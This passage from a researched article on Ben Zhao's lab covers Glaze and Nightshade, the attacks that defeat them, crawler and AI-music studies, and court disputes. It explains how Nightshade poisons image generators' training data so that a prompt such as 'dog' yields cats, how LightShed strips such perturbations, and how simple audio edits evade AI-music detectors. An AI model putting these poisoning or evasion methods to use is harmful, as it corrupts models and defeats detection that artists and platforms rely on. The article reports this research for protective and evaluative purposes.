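3. It makes small changes to the original until a feature extractor reads it as similar to the copy.

The last step solves

minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p

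Here x is the artwork, δ is the change, T is the target style and Ω(x, T) is a copy of the artwork in that style. Φ is the feature extractor, Dist is the distance between two sets of features, and p limits how visible the change can be. Since the original and the copy differ mainly in style, δ mostly alters the features that represent style. The artist posts x + δ, and a generator fine-tuned on such pictures learns a mixture of the artist's style and the target style.

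Shan and colleagues had artists judge the results because they thought no automatic measure of style imitation was reliable. The artists compared imitations with real works and rated the protection successful 93% of the time with Glaze, against less than 5% without it. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, the figure was still 87%. More than 92% of the artists said they would post pictures with this level of change, and a third said they would accept plainly visible changes.

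The lab also tested Glaze against the method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used against Fawkes, and artists still rated the protection successful more than 88% of the time. Shan and colleagues explained that a face recogniser gives either the right name or the wrong one, so a weakened perturbation often has no effect. An image generator's output changes gradually, so even a weakened perturbation can spoil a picture that has to look good. This is a reasonable defence of Glaze, but it implies that the critics were right about Fawkes.

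Glaze came out in March 2023, and artists had downloaded it 740,000 times by June. Shan and colleagues warned that it could not help much with work others had already copied, and that someone would probably defeat it eventually. They hoped it would give artists some protection while legal and regulatory efforts caught up.

The first serious attack, IMPRESS, came within the year. The lab replied that IMPRESS had been evaluated with automated scores instead of human judges, and that it worked poorly on artists with little work in the generator's training data. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) answered both points in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They asked online workers to compare imitations based on protected and unprotected art. Workers should prefer the imitations based on protected art about 50% of the time if the protection had no effect,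 and almost never if it worked perfectly. When the researchers 
attacked Glaze with their best method, which relied on tools older than Glaze, workers typically preferred those imitations about 40% of the time. Across the three protection tools tested, the method worked about equally well on historical artists and on living artists with little work in the training data.

They also got 30% without trying to get around Glaze, whereas the lab's own results implied at most 10%. They had only used a different, widely available program for the fine-tuning. Artists can't control which program an imitator uses, so this may be the most damaging result in the paper.

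The two studies asked different people different questions. Most artists that Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to help show the limits of a tool they relied on, so the study used judges who were not artists and may have missed flaws a painter would notice. But many art buyers are not painters either, and an artist can still lose work to an imitation that satisfies them.

Hönig and colleagues told the lab about their results before publishing them. The lab released Glaze 2.1 and said that such attacks reduced the quality of the images. Hönig and colleagues acknowledged that the new version protects against the specific attacks in their paper, but responded that art protected with earlier versions was still vulnerable and that new attacks would follow. A few months later, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results against version 2.1.

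### Nightshade

Glaze protects one artist at a time, and only if the artist knows about it and has a computer that can run it. It also does little to stop a company from training a general model on everyone's work. Nightshade targets those companies with a form of data poisoning that makes a model produce the wrong thing for a particular word, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts with real photos whose captions are clearly about dogs. It uses an image generator to make many images from the prompt "a photo of a cat", then alters each dog photo slightly until its features resemble those of one of the generated cats. Glaze uses the same calculation, but with a different style instead of a different object. To a person, the altered photos still match their captions, but a model that trains on enough of them learns to associate the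 word "dog" with the features of a cat.

Shan and colleagues pointed out that a poisoner only has to outweigh a model's training images for one concept. That takes far fewer than the millions of bad images most researchers had assumed were needed to poison a model trained on hundreds of millions. In a popular dataset of 600 million images, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. Ordinary images of a subject also vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poisoned ones all push it in the same direction. Simply mislabelling photos took between 500 and 1,000 images to work well. Nightshade worked 70% to 80% of the time with 50 images, and more than 84% with 200.

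These figures depend on the scale of the tests. The researchers either trained a small model on one million images or updated a large one with 100,000 new ones. For the small model, the number of poisoned images needed grew in proportion to the clean data, and was about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. If that ratio held for a model trained from scratch on all 600 million images, of which about 0.1% mention dogs, poisoning "dog" would take around 12,000 images. A large group of artists could still produce that many, but it is far more than the "100 or 200" that Zhao mentioned on the podcast.

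The damage spreads to related words, so a company cannot avoid it by replacing "dog" with "puppy". Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled images requested in the style of the fantasy painter Michael Whelan. With 100 poisoned images for each of 250 concepts, the model did worse overall than one from 2017, and with 500 concepts its output was close to random noise.

The lab released Nightshade in early 2024, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in five days. Zheng said on the podcast that the aim was to make unlicensed data expensive. A company that has to search for poisoned images or repair a damaged model may find it cheaper to pay the artists.

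That argument depends on how hard the images are to find. The filters that Shan and colleagues tried caught fewer than half of them, though the team noted that a purpose-built filter might do better. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a detector that caught 99.98% of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones. It could also remove the perturbation, and it worked on Glaze too. Co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi told the University of Cambridge that his team saw the work as "a chance to co-evolve defenses" and wanted to help artists get better tools.

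Shan and colleagues had argued in their original paper that even if companies could detect Nightshade efficiently, it would work as a "do-not-train" filter, because companies would leave the marked images out. That argument fails if a program can also clean the images, since a company could then train on them anyway. But cleaning every image in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, according to *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025), which instead proposes an image encoder that resists such perturbations.

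Later work has mostly supported the critics. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes LightShed's success to the regular structure of the perturbations, which makes them easier to separate from the picture, and suggests that less regular ones might last longer. LightShed needed examples made with the protection tools, but according to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026), general-purpose image models can defeat the protections without that training. In March 2025, Chicago magazine reported that the lab was working on a combined version of Glaze and Nightshade.

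Both sides think artists ultimately need protection that does not depend on perturbations, but they disagree about whether an imperfect tool is better than none in the meantime. The critics' worry about false security applies most to people who could keep their photos private. Most artists find customers by showing their work, and many would post it with or without Glaze. For them, the tool's main drawbacks are some loss of image quality and the computing time it takes, as long as they know it may fail.

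### Zhao's reasons, 2023 to 2025

The Glaze paper justified the work by reporting that art students were already quitting and professionals were already losing income to models that copied them. On the podcast in 2024, Zhao gave the example of Kelly McKernan, a painter whose name the image generator Midjourney had offered to users as a sample style. He said McKernan went from a comfortable living to worrying about rent within about a year. He also said that young artists were leaving the field "in record numbers", but gave no figures.

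Zhao called opt-out lists a "mirage of consent", because artists cannot prove that a company ignored their opt-out and smaller companies don't have to offer the lists. He wanted Nightshade to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". He testified to the Illinois legislature in November 2023. He also said he would be glad if new laws made Glaze and Nightshade unnecessary.

Zhao's low opinion of generative AI was also part of his case. He told Chicago magazine that it was "the most useless of AI things", and said on the podcast that language models were reaching their peak. That forecast was wrong, but the argument about consent does not depend on it. If anything, better models make imitation a bigger threat to artists.

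Zheng focused more on the people using the tools. She said the lab tried to help whoever was weakest in dealing with a technology, and she hoped Glaze and Nightshade would show young people that they "have agency". One of the couple's daughters had made a school poster that read "Don't Generate My Life".

Working with artists also changed how the lab chose and judged its projects. In the fake-review study, the researchers had paid strangers to take part and tried to fool them. For Glaze, artists said how much visible change they would accept, decided whether the protection had worked and helped design the interface. Dancers, composers, voice actors and writers have since asked Zhao for something similar. According to Chicago magazine, the lab expects to start afresh with each group by asking what it needs.

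## Measuring AI crawlers and AI-generated music, 2024 to 2026

Glaze and Nightshade are meant to make copies of an artist's pictures less useful, but many artists would rather prevent the copying. The usual way to ask crawlers to stay away is robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages they should not visit, but crawlers can ignore it. In 2024, Zhao and researchers at the University of California, San Diego studied whether robots.txt helped artists. He had worked on limiting crawlers once before, with SpikeStrip in 2010, but this project was mainly a measurement study, like the one on Renren.

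### Artists and robots.txt

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of those artists said they would probably use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. As in the Glaze survey, respondents were probably more worried about AI than most artists, and nearly three in five already used Glaze.

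Artists who know about the file often can't change it. The researchers looked at 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file, and none of the artists using that version had done so. Squarespace had a button for asking ten AI crawlers to stay away, but only 17% of its artists had turned it on.

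Large publishers are in a stronger position. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's main crawler, many after their owners signed licensing deals with the company.

Liu and colleagues tested which crawlers obey by setting up two websites whose robots.txt files told AI crawlers to stay away, then recording every visit for six months from September 2024. Nine AI crawlers visited. Seven obeyed, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Apple and Amazon, while ByteDance's crawler read the file and ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, visited once without reading the file. In a second test, the researchers asked AI assistants to open the pages. This time the ChatGPT crawler obeyed, as did Meta's assistant, but only one of the 23 crawlers that other companies ran for ChatGPT add-ons obeyed.

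The artists were therefore too pessimistic about most of the big companies' crawlers, at least those that identify themselves. The test would have missed a crawler posing as an ordinary browser. Even if crawlers obey now, that doesn't help with pictures that companies collected earlier.

A website can also refuse to send its pages to AI crawlers, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many sites, offers a setting for this. But Google and Apple use the same crawlers for search and AI training, so a site that blocks them may disappear from search results. Neither method protects a picture that someone has reposted on another site.

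### Matching Spotify to Deezer

Zhao's interest in AI music began on a family holiday in Italy, where he heard some songs on the radio. He downloaded them when he got home and began to suspect that they were AI-generated. He checked and found that they were, which he called "a wake-up call" in an interview quoted by Lovelace (2026) in *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity*.

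In June 2026, Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*, reported how much AI music there was on Spotify and how much of it was AI slop, meaning low-effort content that people produce in bulk, usually for revenue. Spotify does not label AI music, and downloading millions of songs to test them would probably have infringed copyright. The researchers combined two other sources instead:

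1. Anna's Archive, an activist group, had published details of 256 million Spotify tracks, including titles, artists, release dates and play counts.
2. Deezer, a French streaming service, uses its own detector to label albums that contain AI music.

A program searched Deezer for each track released on Spotify since January 2024. It accepted a match when enough details agreed, such as the track title, the release year and all the artists' names. The matches provided labels for 40.7 million of about 53 million tracks. Most of the rest came from countries where Deezer is not available. When the researchers checked 1,000 albums by hand, 99.6% of the matches were correct. They used no audio from Spotify, but their main source was created by mass scraping, which artists object to.

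The labels are less certain than the matches because Deezer labels a whole album as AI if any track on it is, so the count may include some human-made songs. Wu and colleagues looked at a few well-known AI acts and found that they did not mix AI and human-made songs, but less famous musicians may do so.

Deezer's detector also misses some AI music, including tracks the researchers made with two free, open-source generators. It probably misses few such songs, because when the researchers ran a detector for those generators on 10,000 supposedly human-made songs, they identified only 0.4% as AI. False alarms also seem rare. An open version of Deezer's method wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human songs, which would be roughly 30,000 tracks in this dataset, compared with some nine million labelled as AI. However, all the human songs in that test came out before 2021, so it does not show how the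 method classifies recent songs made partly with AI tools.

### How much AI music there is, and who hears it

AI tracks rose from less than 1% of new weekly releases in January 2024 to more than 40% in early November 2025. The paper dates its catalogue data to July 2025 and does not explain how it counted releases in November. Deezer's own figures show a similar trend, with AI tracks making up 39% of its daily uploads in January 2026 and 44% in April. Both sets of figures rely on the same detector, so they are not independent.

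Few people listen to this music:

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks with under 1,000 plays since release | 93% | 64% |
| Tracks with at least 100,000 plays, January to May 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Average tracks per active artist since 2024 | 27 | 13 |
| Average time between an artist's releases | 16 days | over 50 days |
| Rise in typical daily plays per track after an artist's first big hit | 5 times | 16 times |

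Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year and does not show exact counts below 1,000. The 93% therefore includes tracks with no plays and tracks with several hundred. Most human-made music also falls below 1,000 plays, so a low play count alone does not make a track slop.

Wu and colleagues instead defined slop artists by volume, as those who released at least 30 AI tracks a month. Only 2.7% of AI artists met that threshold, but from October 2025 they released more tracks each month than all other AI artists combined. The definition is rough, since it would miss someone who spread thousands of songs across many artist names and include a careful musician who worked very fast. But the range of styles also suggests mass production, since the most varied 1% of AI musicians had each covered more than 12 genres.

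Spotify's recommendations rarely led from human music to AI music. The researchers simulated listeners who started with a popular human-made song and followed recommendations for 20 more, and 4.4% of these sessions included an AI track. Once a listener reached an AI track, though, the next song was also AI-generated 39% of the time.

### Slop as a form of spam

Wu and colleagues compare this business to email spam, citing *Spamalytics* (2008) and *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which other researchers traced how spammers made money. Spam could be profitable even if almost everyone ignored it, because each additional message cost so little to send. Music is now similar, since a year of distribution and a subscription to Suno, a popular music generator, together cost about $126 and cover 6,000 songs, or about two cents each.

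AI music earned an estimated $13.4 million on Spotify from January to May 2026, about 0.3% of all royalties. That averages around $1.40 for each of some nine million tracks, far more than a track costs to make. But about 93% of the tracks earned nothing, and three quarters of the rest earned less than $10. The money comes from occasional hits, which gives producers a reason to keep uploading.

The comparison is limited because spammers needed real customers, whereas a slop producer can use bots to play the songs. Deezer considers 85% of the streams of AI tracks on its service fraudulent. The Spotify play counts do not separate bots from people, so the real audience may be even smaller than it looks, and some of the estimated profit may come from fraud.

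Spotify and most of its rivals accept music only through approved distributors, so distributors are an obvious place to stop low-quality AI music. In late 2025, the researchers made 88 songs with four AI generators and sent eight to each of 11 distributors. Nine distributors accepted all eight, including four of the five that said they did not distribute AI music. The other two rejected 15 songs between them, but neither gave AI as the reason. Only two distributors identified any of the songs as AI, and both allowed AI music.

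This shows that the bans were weakly enforced, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers left out distributors that required proof of identity or an exclusive contract, and they uploaded at most two songs a day to each of the others. Someone who uploaded hundreds might attract more attention. Wu and colleagues suggest charging more for bulk uploads, limiting how many tracks a musician can release, or checking identities. These measures would make slop less profitable even when a detector missed it, but the higher prices would also affect human musicians who release a lot of music.

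### Detectors under attack

The researchers tested four detectors on 1,000 human songs and 1,000 AI songs from Suno and its rival Udio. The best was the open version of Deezer's method, which was right 99.6% of the time. It looks for regular peaks that the generators leave in a song's sound frequencies.

The researchers then altered 20 new Suno songs and sent them to Deezer through a distributor. They compressed five, changed the pitch of five, added reverb to five and passed five through a program that rebuilds the audio. Deezer's detector missed all 20. Only the pitch change was noticeable to listeners.

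Retraining the open version on songs altered in these ways raised its accuracy on them to 95%, while its accuracy on unaltered music fell from 99% to 98%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining may not help against a change the detector has never seen. They reported the weakness to Deezer, which said it was working on the problem and had found little sign of people trying to fool its detector. If that is right, the weakness matters more for future detection than for the labels in the study. Slop producers have had little reason to evade detection because most services do not label AI music.

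### Quicksilver and ETCH

In April 2026, the lab released Quicksilver, a browser extension and Mac app that detects whether a song came from Suno or Udio. It uses Deezer's published method and needs about 30 seconds of audio, which it analyses on the user's computer. The University of Chicago's *Is that song AI-generated?* reports that even professional musicians did only slightly better than chance at telling AI songs from human ones. Zhao told Lovelace that he pushed for the tool because he "needed it" and was its first user.

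Quicksilver scored 99.75% in the music study. The paper describes it only as another version of Deezer's approach and does not mention that the authors' own lab built it. Lovelace also found it accurate, but tested it on three well-known AI songs and no human ones.

Quicksilver was the first product of ETCH (Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity), the nonprofit that Zhao and Zheng launched the same month, with Zhao as president. He told Lovelace he had worked with so many creative people that he needed "a non-academic way to engage with them". He said a race for profit had caused much of the harm from AI, and the lab wanted to protect human creativity, "not profit from its adversity".

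ETCH is a nonprofit and cannot pass profits to owners, but it may still earn money. Zhao said its tools would always be free for individual artists, but that companies had asked about licences and the income could fund its work. ETCH therefore has an interest in how serious the problem looks, since the lab measures the problem, argues that better detection is needed, and offers a detector that companies may pay for. Because the lab relies on Deezer's labels, readers can compare its counts with figures from another company, though Deezer also sells detection technology.

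Zhao explained his work in more personal terms in 2026 than in 2019. When Lovelace asked him why he did it, in *Meet the computer scientist seeking to save human creativity*, he answered, "Basic human empathy." He told Dang, in *Protecting Artists from AI*, that he had seen people with 20 or 30 years in art "now driving Ubers to feed their families". He also blamed his own profession, saying his generation of computer scientists had "failed because we didn't study ethics".

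### Expert witness

Zhao had testified to Illinois legislators in 2023, and by 2025 he was an expert for authors and artists suing AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. To sue on behalf of other copyright owners, they had to show a practical way to identify the books.

Zhao proposed hashing, in which a program turns a piece of text into a short code. Identical pieces give identical codes, so a program can split each file into pieces and compare their codes with those of known books. This can identify a book even if the pirate library gave it the wrong title. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) allowed a group claim over two of the three pirate collections. It relied first on the libraries' catalogues, and cited Zhao's method as a way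 to find and correct errors in them. Bishop wrote in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and argued that too much of the money would go to publishers.

The work used Zhao's experience of matching records on a large scale, but this time he was working for one side in a dispute. His role became a problem in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, brought by artists including Karla Ortiz and Greg Rutkowski. The artists' lawyers wanted him to examine the defendants' source code and training data. The defendants accepted that he was qualified, but did not want the developer of Nightshade to see either.

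In *Declaration of Dr. Ben Yanbin Zhao*, Zhao (2025) replied that his tools were free and non-commercial, that their development was essentially complete, and that the companies' data would not help him improve them. He also offered to accept limits on his access to documents about bypassing Glaze or Nightshade. He said neither tool was intended to disrupt a model's initial training, only later fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the Nightshade paper's tests on models trained from scratch.

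In July 2025, a magistrate judge sided with the companies. The court's *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025) found that Zhao's research put him in an "adversarial posture" towards them. The judge accepted that Glaze and Nightshade were finished, but noted that he had not agreed to stop developing other poisoning tools. She was concerned that the information could influence his later work even if he tried to keep the two apart, though she did not suggest he would misuse it on purpose. She also thought the artists could find another expert, and pointed out that Emily Wenger, one of his former students, was already serving as one in a similar case against Google.

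The artists appealed to the district judge. In response, Stability AI's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025) pointed to Hemlock, a new poisoning tool from Zhao's lab. In the Hemlock paper, the researchers had complained that they could not get details of the training data for one of Stability AI's models. Those details were part of the information the artists' lawyers wanted to show Zhao. This was probably the companies' best argument, because it concerned research he was still doing.

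The court's *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025) upheld the ban in August. The district judge acknowledged that the ruling extended the idea of a competitor to include an academic whose tools could disrupt a company's products. Zhao could still testify for the artists, but without seeing the companies' most confidential material. Zhao said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had either not objected to his access in the book cases or not pursued their objections.
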